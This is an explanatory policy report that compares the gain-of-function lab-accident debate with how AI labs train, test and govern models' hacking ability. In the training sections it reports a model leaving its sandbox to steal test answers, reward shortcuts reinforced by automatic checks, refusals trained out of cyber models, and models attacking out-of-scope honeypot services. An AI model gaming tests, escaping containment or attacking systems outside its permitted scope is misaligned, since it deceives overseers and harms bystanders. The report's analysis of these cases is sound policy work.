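Fouchier reduced the estimated chance of spread even more. He divided the range of 5 to 60 percent by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, and by 100 again because quarantine would reduce the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one at most. He then halved it because the virus was adapted to ferrets and spread less well than ordinary flu even among them. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

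| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory per year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Spread, once someone is infected | 5 to 60 percent | 0.00025 to 0.003 percent | 20,000-fold |
| Infection and spread, per laboratory per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40-million-fold |

The figures in this comparison differ most on the chance of spread, and nearly all of that difference comes from the two divisions by 100. If NIAID's infection rate replaced the select agent data, the infection figures would differ by a factor of 100,000, more than the spread figures do.

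A lot depends on whether people notice an accident. A laboratory can't quarantine or treat a worker who doesn't know they were exposed, and Fouchier assumed that exposures were unlikely to go unnoticed.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed that assumption in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. In the three CDC accidents of 2014, involving anthrax, bird flu and Ebola, staff sent dangerous material out of containment believing it was harmless. Vaccinating and quarantining one laboratory's staff does not protect people in another laboratory who receive a mislabeled sample. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited a review that found most laboratory infections have no identified cause.

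They had several objections to the numbers:

- Even when an exposure is caught in time, vaccines and drugs probably make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.
- The original infection rate already included many vaccinated and treated workers, so Fouchier had counted those protections twice.
- A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044. That is about 0.15 percent, close to the 0.2 percent they had started with.

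These objections challenge the assumptions that contribute most to Fouchier's result, but they don't support the original, higher estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that his extra precautions deserved some credit and left it to impartial assessors to decide how much. Removing both divisions by 100 from Fouchier's calculation would still give one spreading infection in about 3 million years. Getting close to the higher estimate also requires rejecting his infection rate.

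Fouchier pointed out that a decade of similar studies had produced no recorded infections. That is evidence against a very high risk, but a decade is too short to rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. He also argued that flu pandemics arise naturally about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to be natural than to come from a laboratory. That may well be right, but the risk of a laboratory accident adds to the natural risk, and the research is worth that added risk only if it reduces the natural risk by more.

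Fouchier's point about ferrets weakened his own case. Scientists had justified the experiments as a way to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses. If viruses adapted to ferrets are mostly harmless to people, those mutations are a poor warning sign. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of the strains made this way were dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall by three quarters but remain very high, and health officials who relied on the results would be responding to the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier answered that animal experiments still teach scientists how airborne transmission works, as long as they check the results before applying them to people.

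### What the Gryphon study added

NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits independently, and asked it to measure the absolute risk of an accident. Two members of the team explain why they couldn't in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents, and apparently no count of its high-containment laboratories.

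The team found that human error was the main source of risk. For example, it estimated that the chance of a worker responding wrongly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm was about 30 times the chance of the fan failing. It found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, so it borrowed most of its figures from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The finding about human error supports Lipsitch and Inglesby on the most important point in their dispute with Fouchier, because the benefit of his safeguards depends on people responding correctly after an accident.

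Gryphon could still compare altered viruses with natural ones. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the NSABB that a flu virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of those it infected. For bird flu, only making the virus more transmissible among people could raise the risk significantly. Even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents would cause a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become a pandemic.

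These comparisons let a reviewer identify the most dangerous experiments without settling the argument about absolute risk. The study also examined theft and sabotage, which the published calculations had left out. A member of the public who was secretly infected would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them. Even one such attack every 50 to 200 years would be as dangerous as all the accidents combined. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

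Gryphon found that some coronavirus experiments were critical for developing animal models of human disease, which researchers need to test drugs and vaccines. For other purposes, safer methods could also work.

The study had clear limits. Casagrande warned that nobody can calculate how fast a virus would spread through a city from how much better it spreads among caged ferrets. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* that outside experts had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages. Without an absolute figure, nobody could say whether even the baseline risk was acceptable. Ritterson and Casagrande thought this distracted people from the policy questions.

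One proposal in the dispute was a national system for reporting laboratory accidents and near misses, modeled on aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after a United Airlines flight had nearly crashed for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the rest of the industry. Federal aviation officials then set up a system that let people report mistakes without being blamed. The NSABB recommended something similar for laboratories, but the 2017 White House guidance did not adopt it.

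### Four proposals in seven years

The P3CO review could be strict with the proposals it received. HHS required changes to the two it examined in 2018. It funded only part of a third proposal, submitted in 2019, leaving out the work on enhanced pathogens. It rejected a fourth in 2024.

Fewer projects were reviewed than the policy's designers expected, according to Epstein, who compares the number with a survey of biosafety professionals. Of the 361 who answered the question, 63 said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but their answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research. Either many of these professionals misunderstood the definition, or most of the research was escaping review.

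Gerald Parker, a former senior health and defense official, blamed poor preparation. He told a Senate committee that the policy came without detailed guidance, timelines or the resources to carry it out (Parker, 2024, *Statement for the Record*). Institutions had no public criteria for reliably identifying the projects that needed review.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the policy was unclear about how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. By then HHS had reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. GAO's main recommendations, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, were that HHS set a standard for the phrase "reasonably anticipated,"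 which determined whether a project needed review, and tell the public more about the reviewers and their expertise.

The most disputed case never reached the HHS panel. NIH had funded a project by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance in which scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from several coronaviruses into a bat virus. Spike proteins help a virus enter cells. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO applied. Defenders of that decision say the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that NIH relied largely on EcoHealth's own assurances. NIH says the viruses in the project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it, but that does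 not settle whether NIH should have relied on a grantee to judge the danger of its own research.

The definition may have been too narrow. According to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the NSABB warned in 2023 that the focus on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could miss some dangerous work. COVID-19, for example, caused a devastating pandemic even though by one estimate it killed about 1.1 percent of people with known cases in the US, far below the 5 percent in Gryphon's comparison.

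### The second stop

The 40 or so suspensions of 2025 reached further than the 2014 pause, since many concerned tuberculosis, which the earlier pause did not cover. In a memo, NIH asked its own scientists to identify work that might fall under the president's order and to find safe ways to halt it, while its safety officers searched the agency's records. NIH also announced that it would not accept requests for exceptions, though ten exemptions had been granted under the earlier pause.

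The new policy came out more than ten months after the president's deadline, and the government had been slow before. The NSABB proposed a system for reviewing dual-use research in 2007, but the government adopted one only in 2012, after the ferret experiments. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 editorial, noted that experiments had continued during that earlier delay but could not continue during the pause then under way. It warned that in a long moratorium important work might never happen or might move elsewhere.

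### Critics who want stricter review

Many critics object that researchers and their funders judge their own work. Under P3CO, the HHS panel examined only what a funding agency chose to send it, and NIH had an interest in seeing its grants go ahead. Outside experts also lost some influence. The National Academies report that, after the ferret controversy, the government removed the NSABB's power to review specific experiments.

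Reviewers need researchers' knowledge, but that doesn't mean researchers or their funders should make the decision. The usual objection to outside review is that outsiders don't know enough about the work. Even Gryphon, which the government had hired for its independence, had to ask researchers how often they did certain experiments and how much virus they used. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people with no stake in the outcome to direct the risk assessment.

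Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check the reviews. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish its reviews in advance. There are reasons to keep some findings secret. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm told reporters in 2017 that health officials needed to know whether genetic changes could make Ebola airborne, but that the answer should not be made public. The need to keep such findings secret hardly justifies withholding the reviewers' names or their reasons for approving a project.

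Other critics wanted the rules to apply to everyone. In 2017, Lipsitch argued for a moratorium that included privately funded experiments, which would have needed authority from Congress. Parker told the Senate that even for federally funded work, the government rarely withheld money as a punishment.

### Critics who want narrower rules

Virologists complained, by contrast, that vague rules interfered with ordinary public health work. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes some scientists' concern that a loosely defined ban could cover modifying seasonal flu to make vaccines. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that about 24 percent of the papers it identified on gain- and loss-of-function research related to vaccine development. It concluded that the two kinds of research are closely intertwined and will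 be difficult to regulate.

It is harder to tell how much useful work the 2014 pause prevented. Schultz-Cherry's letter is good evidence that officials sometimes applied the pause too broadly, but the Congressional Research Service described the pause's overall impact as unclear. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that it did not apply to surveillance or vaccine development, and the government eventually exempted nearly half of the paused projects.

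Some researchers rejected the phrase "reasonably anticipated", arguing that nobody would need to do an experiment whose result was already known. Epstein replies that a review can prevent something only if it comes before the experiment, so reviewers must anticipate the results. The phrase also troubled people who wanted stricter rules, because an undefined standard can let a dangerous project through as easily as it can catch a harmless one.

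In 2017, the government tried to reassure virologists by excluding surveillance and vaccine development from the definition of an enhanced pathogen. The NSABB had expected that such work would rarely need extra review, but it wanted reviewers to see any study that would create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen. Under the government's rule, a vaccine project was exempt even if it created such a pathogen.

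## How do AI labs train and measure the ability to hack?

Labs can teach a model to hack by giving it practice computers to attack and rewarding it when it gets in. But much of the hacking ability in today's strongest models seems to be a by-product of general training. The practice computers also serve as tests, and scores on them rose very quickly in 2026. In April the best model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in only some of its attempts. By December two models were breaking into a much harder network every time.

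### Practice, check and reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts instead of copying examples that people have written. For hacking, each round has four steps:

1. The lab sets up a practice system with a weakness in it and hides a secret where an ordinary user can't read it.
2. The model attacks the system. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, sometimes hundreds of times.
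3. A program checks whether the model has found the secret.
4. If it has, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make that behavior more likely. If it hasn't, the software makes the behavior less likely.

Over many rounds the model keeps the approaches that worked, including some that nobody showed it.

Security suits this method because a program can check the results, for example by testing whether a stolen password is correct. A lab that wants to train a better writer needs human graders or another model's ratings, because no program can reliably tell whether an essay is good. Failed attempts also have almost no consequences, since the lab can wipe and restore a practice system and run many copies at once. Practice material is plentiful because security specialists have held hacking contests for decades and public databases describe thousands of old vulnerabilities.

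The check confirms the result but not the method. A model that finds a shortcut earns the same reward as one that does the intended work, so training can reinforce the shortcut. Models can also take shortcuts in tests, as OpenAI's model did in July when it left its sandbox to steal the answers.

### CTF-Dojo, a documented example

OpenAI has named the skills it trained into its hacking models but has said little about how it trained them. The fullest public account of such training comes from a much smaller project. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes turning 658 old hacking-contest challenges into practice systems for open-weight models. Zhuo did the work as an intern at Amazon.

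The challenges come from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which players break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden string of text called the flag. All of them were in a public teaching archive at Arizona State University. An experienced person can take up to an hour to get one old challenge running again. The team instead had a language model write the setup files, which took an average of half a second per challenge, and 98 percent of the resulting systems passed three rounds of checks.

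Next, the team collected examples of success by having two existing models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the challenges, with a limit of 40 steps per attempt. Many attempts stalled, so the team added hints from write-ups, the explanations that contest players publish afterwards, and later removed the hints from the records. It also varied incidental details of each system between attempts so that the models would learn methods rather than particular settings.

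The models solved 274 of the challenges and produced 1,006 successful attempts. The team kept at most two attempts per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate, and discarded very long records, which left 486.

Finally, the team trained three sizes of another open-weight model, Qwen3, on those 486 records. This method is related to reinforcement learning but simpler. The models imitated recorded successes, and the team discarded failures instead of penalizing the models for them. The automatic check still determined which behavior the models would learn.

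Scores on three sets of contest problems rose by up to 11.6 percentage points. The largest model solved 31.9 percent of the problems on its first try, matching some much better-funded models of the time. The team had removed from the training set the three challenges that also appeared in the tests, so the models had not already seen the answers.

A score of 31.9 percent is modest, and contest problems are smaller and tidier than real software. But the gain is notable because it required so little. The challenges were public, the starting models were free to download, and the training data had only 486 records.

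### ExploitGym

A lab can use a practice system as a test by recording the model's score without updating its weights. ExploitGym, the set of 898 tasks built from real software flaws, could in principle be used for training or testing. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used it as a test in their paper *ExploitGym*. University researchers designed it, while staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

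The tasks include 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may do no more than crash the program, and the model has to develop it into an attack that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have.

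As in a contest, a hidden flag proves that the attack worked. A second AI system then reads the record to judge whether the attack used the flaw in question or some other route. The researchers tested two judges on 58 attacks that human experts had labeled. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

In the main experiment, each model had one attempt at each task and two hours to complete it. The researchers switched off the companies' safeguards and the standard defenses that make flaws harder to exploit, such as shuffling the positions of code and data in memory. They then turned the defenses back on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

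| Model | Flag captured by any route | Solved through the given flaw | Solved again with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Ordinary defenses stopped most of the attacks. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks, or 5 percent, with those defenses in place. That rate is serious for an attacker with many targets, because real software relies on these defenses.

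The first two columns of figures differ because the models captured some flags through a flaw other than the one they were given. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags this way, and Mythos Preview 69. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it rejected the given flaw as useless and searched for another. These attempts count as failures in the official score, but they suggest that the models can find flaws as well as exploit them. Some of the flaws, however, may have been old ones that the models had learned about in training.

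The official scores probably understate what the strongest models could do with more time. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 stalled at about 15 within half an hour. With these longer runs included, at least one of the models solved 239 tasks. Nobody knows how many of the rest are solvable, since some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit in this way.

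Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain. Mythos Preview had extra written instructions, and only one judge checked its results. That judge was the one that had disagreed with the experts, both times by accepting an attack that used the wrong flaw. GPT-5.5 also had more successes on the Linux kernel (22 to 12), which the researchers consider the hardest of the three areas.

None of these scores measures what an ordinary customer could do. When the researchers turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 solved nothing, and the filters blocked it before it took any action in 88 percent of cases.

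### Zero Energy

Exploiting one flaw is only part of a real intrusion. To take over a company's network, an attacker must also explore it, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on these skills in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they can attack safely.

Its earlier range, The Last Ones, represented the small, weakly defended company. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. According to gentic.news, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten.

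The institute went on to build harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Success on it is therefore better evidence of real-world ability than success on a range with a planted route, because a real attacker can't be sure that a way in exists.

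GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

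Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The lack of defenders probably matters most, because a five-hour attack gives people time to notice it and respond. The test can't show whether they would have done so in time.

The setup error matters less if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, since it still failed. Twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable against this particular network, but another company's network might present different obstacles. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless took the result as a reason for organizations to reassess their resilience now.

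### How much of the ability is a by-product?

The models with the strongest results in these tests were not sold as hacking tools. Happe and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had no specific training for cybersecurity, yet it solved more than ten times as many ExploitGym tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many as GPT-5.4. Gentic.news reported that the AI Security Institute, after testing GPT-5.5, warned that hacking ability was emerging from general improvements in AI.

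The next generation brought another large increase. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

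General training could plausibly make a model better at hacking. Learning to repair code teaches it how code breaks, and long attacks require planning and recovering from mistakes, which labs train for in many other kinds of work.

But these comparisons can't prove that the ability was purely a by-product. A company can call a model general-purpose and still have included security exercises in its training. It would have reason to, because exercises with automatic checks help teach a model to reason through long tasks. Outsiders see only the finished model. There is at least a direct statement about Mythos Preview's training, but for the other models the evidence is mostly how the companies describe and sell them.

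Newer models don't always score higher on hacking tests. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Wang and colleagues read Opus 4.7's attempts and found that it often concluded early that a flaw was not exploitable. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of persistence as much as a lack of skill.

### What deliberate training adds

Comparing a model before and after cyber training is a better way to measure the training's effect. OpenAI's products make this possible. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company released four models specifically for cybersecurity in 2026 and restricted them to approved users.

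OpenAI fully released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is built on GPT-5.5, in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) quotes the company calling the new version "more permissive and more capable." According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, it scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5. The difference was larger on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95 percent.

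Cyber training appears to have added a substantial 14 percentage points to the ExploitGym score, but a change in test conditions seems to have added almost as much. In the original study, GPT-5.5 had 120 successes, a rate of only 13.4 percent. By June its score had nearly doubled without the specialized training, a rise of about 13 percentage points, presumably because the test conditions were different.

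OpenAI had a newer version of the test by August, when it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the model's training was meant to improve specialized skills, such as finding zero-days and combining several exploits into one attack, and to reduce refusals.

The second aim produced the bigger change. OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to requests for help with advanced offensive tasks, such as getting around a login or gaining extra privileges on a system. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 1.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on. Removing the filters around Sol raised its rate only to 2.0 percent, so nearly all of its refusals must have come from the model itself, and OpenAI had to change the weights to remove them.

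The effect on skill was mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that combined finding flaws with reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. It also did worse under the standard rules of ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the number of steps allowed.

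So a model that refused 98 percent of the direct requests could match or beat the specialized version on some demanding offensive tasks in a controlled test. Sol already had much of the skill, and the additional training made it available to users who asked. The ferret experiments involved no comparable change, because a virus does not have refusals that can be removed.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to search real software for flaws. The model found more than 400 in the kernel of a widely used operating system and two in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine. Google has since addressed the two in Chrome. These results don't show how much the specialized training helped. To measure that, OpenAI would have to report what Sol finds when it searches the same code with the same effort.

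The comparison is similar for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained from GPT-6 Astra and released in November. Riley reports that OpenAI considers it better than Astra at most cyber tasks. Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. OpenAI gave both models its top cyber risk rating, "Critical." Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

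### Training a model to stay in scope

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws, and also to stay within the limits that the researcher sets. A penetration tester, for example, has permission to attack only certain systems.

To measure this, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, which draws on the Hugging Face break-in. The model gets a difficult task in an environment with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation, even if it would help the model complete the task.

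Riley reports that without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51 percent of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 percent. When OpenAI added the instructions, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

This large improvement shows that a lab can make a model more careful about its targets without giving up its ability to attack them. But a rate of 0.07 percent would still mean about seven violations in every 10,000 runs, and a fast, cheap model could soon complete that many. The result also comes from testing one kind of opportunity to go out of scope, which OpenAI chose after seeing a model take a similar one, and real networks will contain other kinds. Staying in scope protects bystanders only if the person who sets the scope has permission to attack what is inside it.

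## Could a rule say which training runs it covers?

A rule could fairly easily cover models that a lab trains specifically for hacking. General training is harder to cover, and it has produced much of the hacking ability so far. A rule based on a lab's aims would miss general training, while a rule covering every run with a substantial risk of producing hacking ability would apply to almost everything the leading labs train. Testing what a model can do is a better way to sort the runs, but it can happen only after at least some of the training, and the results depend on the tools the testers give the model.

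US biology policy doesn't answer this question, because it mostly doesn't cover software. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a laboratory in a country of concern. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent that resulted from the computational work. For other computational work, the White House is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

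The policy therefore sets its boundary between designing an organism and making one. Training for offensive cyber capability has no equivalent boundary, because the trained weights are already the working product.

### What a list would name

The list of agents in the 2012 DURC policy worked as a first filter because pathogens have names, and a reviewer could check a proposal against the list in minutes. A list for cyber training could specify models, training materials or amounts of computing power.

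A list of models would soon be out of date. A list written in spring 2026 might have included Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but not GPT-6 Astra, which by December was breaking into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach.

A list of training materials, such as hacking contests and practice networks, would last longer. But it would also cover university projects that use old contest problems, and it would miss Mythos Preview if that model really had no specific training for cybersecurity.

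Computing power is easier to measure, and European regulators already use it to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as a provider of the model. Guidance from July 2025 sets the threshold at about a third of the original training compute, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). Cyber training can use far less compute than that, as CTF-Dojo showed.

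### Lin's comparison with nuclear and biological technology

In a chapter of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), the cyber policy specialist Herbert Lin explained why such lists are hard to write. Rules on dangerous technology usually rely on choke points, such as a scarce material or a facility that few people have. Lin found very few for cyber weapons, his term for software designed to harm or spy on computer systems. Most of these weapons require only a computer and some skill, and people can acquire the skill in many ways. He worked on techniques for penetrating computer systems in high school.

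Harris, the volume's editor, ranked the three technologies by how easily governments can control them. Nuclear technology comes first, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only 15 countries had plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Biology comes second, with more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment under export controls. Cyber weapons come last, because they need no special materials or facilities.

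Lin also pointed to a disagreement about what counts as harm. Almost everyone regards the use of a biological weapon as wrong, but governments consider their own spying beneficial and other countries' spying harmful, and companies need offensive tools to test their defenses. A panel of virologists can agree that a flu strain has become more dangerous without asking who holds it, but a panel reviewing a hacking tool would have more trouble agreeing on its danger without that information.

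Large AI models weaken part of this argument. Lin wrote that hackers build cyber weapons through engineering and exploration, with hardly any link to scientific research, so there was no research stage for a rule to regulate. Training a leading model is such a stage. Few companies can afford the computing power it requires, so a rule could at least identify those runs. Lin's argument still applies to small-scale training like CTF-Dojo's, which anyone can attempt with a downloaded model.

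### The export control that caught defensive tools

Governments have already tried to define hacking software in a rule. Countries use the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members, which numbered 41 in 2015 according to the law firm Steptoe, agreed in December 2013 to control systems for making, operating or delivering "intrusion software."

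Under the definition, which Lin quotes, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract data, change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that the program runs instructions from outside.

That describes both a criminal's exploit and the exploit a researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real, because both get past the protections and make the program run instructions supplied from outside. A toolkit that generates such exploits for penetration testers could therefore need an export license.

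The United States proposed its version on 20 May 2015, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The draft would have required a license to send the controlled items anywhere except Canada and narrowed the exceptions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. Steptoe warned that the burden on companies could be prohibitive.

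Researchers, major software vendors and platforms that run bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) objected. Happe and colleagues explain that such controls interfere with routine work like telling a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The United States declined to adopt the original wording, and after two years of protest the members narrowed the control to allow benign security activities.

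The control also missed some dangerous software. Lin noted that it covered the means of breaking in but not the payload, the part that does the damage. A company could freely export a program that wiped hard drives as long as the program wasn't packaged with a way to break in. The control did have some of its intended effect. VUPEN, a French company that sold vulnerabilities, decided to sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries.

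Applied to AI, the words "specially designed" would probably cover a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber but not Mythos Preview. The later exemption for benign activities would be harder to copy. It works when a researcher sends one exploit to the company that has to fix the flaw, but a model has many users, and the lab's purpose in training it doesn't determine what they do with it.

### Grinbaum and Adomaitis's seven criteria

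A rule could describe the effects that make research dangerous, as the second condition of the DURC policies did, instead of describing a tool. Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis, who work on the ethics of technology at the French research agency CEA, tried to adapt those effects to AI in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023). They rewrote each of the seven categories that the NSABB had proposed for biology in 2007 to apply to language models.

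| Effect in biology | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Help with disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks |
| Weaker immunity | Progress that outpaces countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking tools |
| Resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behavior in digital systems |
| Easier spread | Disguised malicious code, and harmful text that appears faster than people can control it |
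| New hosts | Cheap access, so that more people can misuse the technology |
| More susceptible population | Growing dependence on AI |
| New or re-created agent | New kinds of harm, and automated cyberattacks |

The biological effects are changes that a particular experiment might cause, but most of the rewritten versions are facts about language models in general, or about society. Growing dependence on AI, for example, does not distinguish one training run from another. A reviewer given plans for a translation model and a hacking model could tick most of the same boxes for both.

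Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this breadth and conclude that all powerful generative AI research should count as DURC. They thereby abandon the NSABB's aim of picking out a small set of experiments. Lin had rejected a similar step for information technology. He thought treating the whole field as dual-use made no more sense than treating all of physics or biology that way.

The adaptation also changes the meaning of some categories. A virus that gains new hosts can infect more kinds of victim, whereas cheap access to a model increases the number of attackers. A closer match to the virus would be a model that learns to attack a new kind of target, such as the controllers in a power plant.

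The proposal is easier to defend as a call for attention than as a legal test. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to prohibit the research and say the label might lead only to voluntary commitments. They value it partly as a political signal that language models now matter to society as a whole. They also object that scientists following biology's guidelines had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard that is hard to apply in a laboratory. Their first practical recommendation is to test models for potential abuse. A regulator would learn more from such tests than from the seven criteria.

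### A cyber version of the DGOF definition

The definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research in the 2026 policy is stricter than the DURC criteria, because it combines a listed outcome with serious consequences for society. A cyber version could cover training that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

1. finding unknown, exploitable flaws in widely used software;
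2. building exploits that work when the software's normal defenses are on;
3. breaking into a company's network without human help;
4. evading security monitoring or erasing the traces of an attack;
5. spreading from one system to another without human direction;
6. disabling physical equipment that computers control;
7. complying with requests for any of the above that the model used to refuse.

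Evading monitoring and spreading between systems have fairly close counterparts in biology. The last outcome has none, but without it the definition could miss training that makes an existing skill available to more people.

The training would also have to be capable of seriously harming society. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale that could make this condition more precise. Its "high" risk level includes widespread data breaches and harm to critical infrastructure that can spread across industries and is hard to reverse. The top level includes harms such as loss of life, for example from tampering with a hospital's backup power. The scale is designed for judging single requests to a model, so a regulator would have to adapt it to training runs.

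Their work also shows why the outcomes should be technical. They gave three leading models the same request with two different introductions, and all three refused one version and complied with the other. A regulator who relied on a lab's stated purpose could make a similar mistake, since the lab could call the same exercises attack training or defensive research.

### Three training runs

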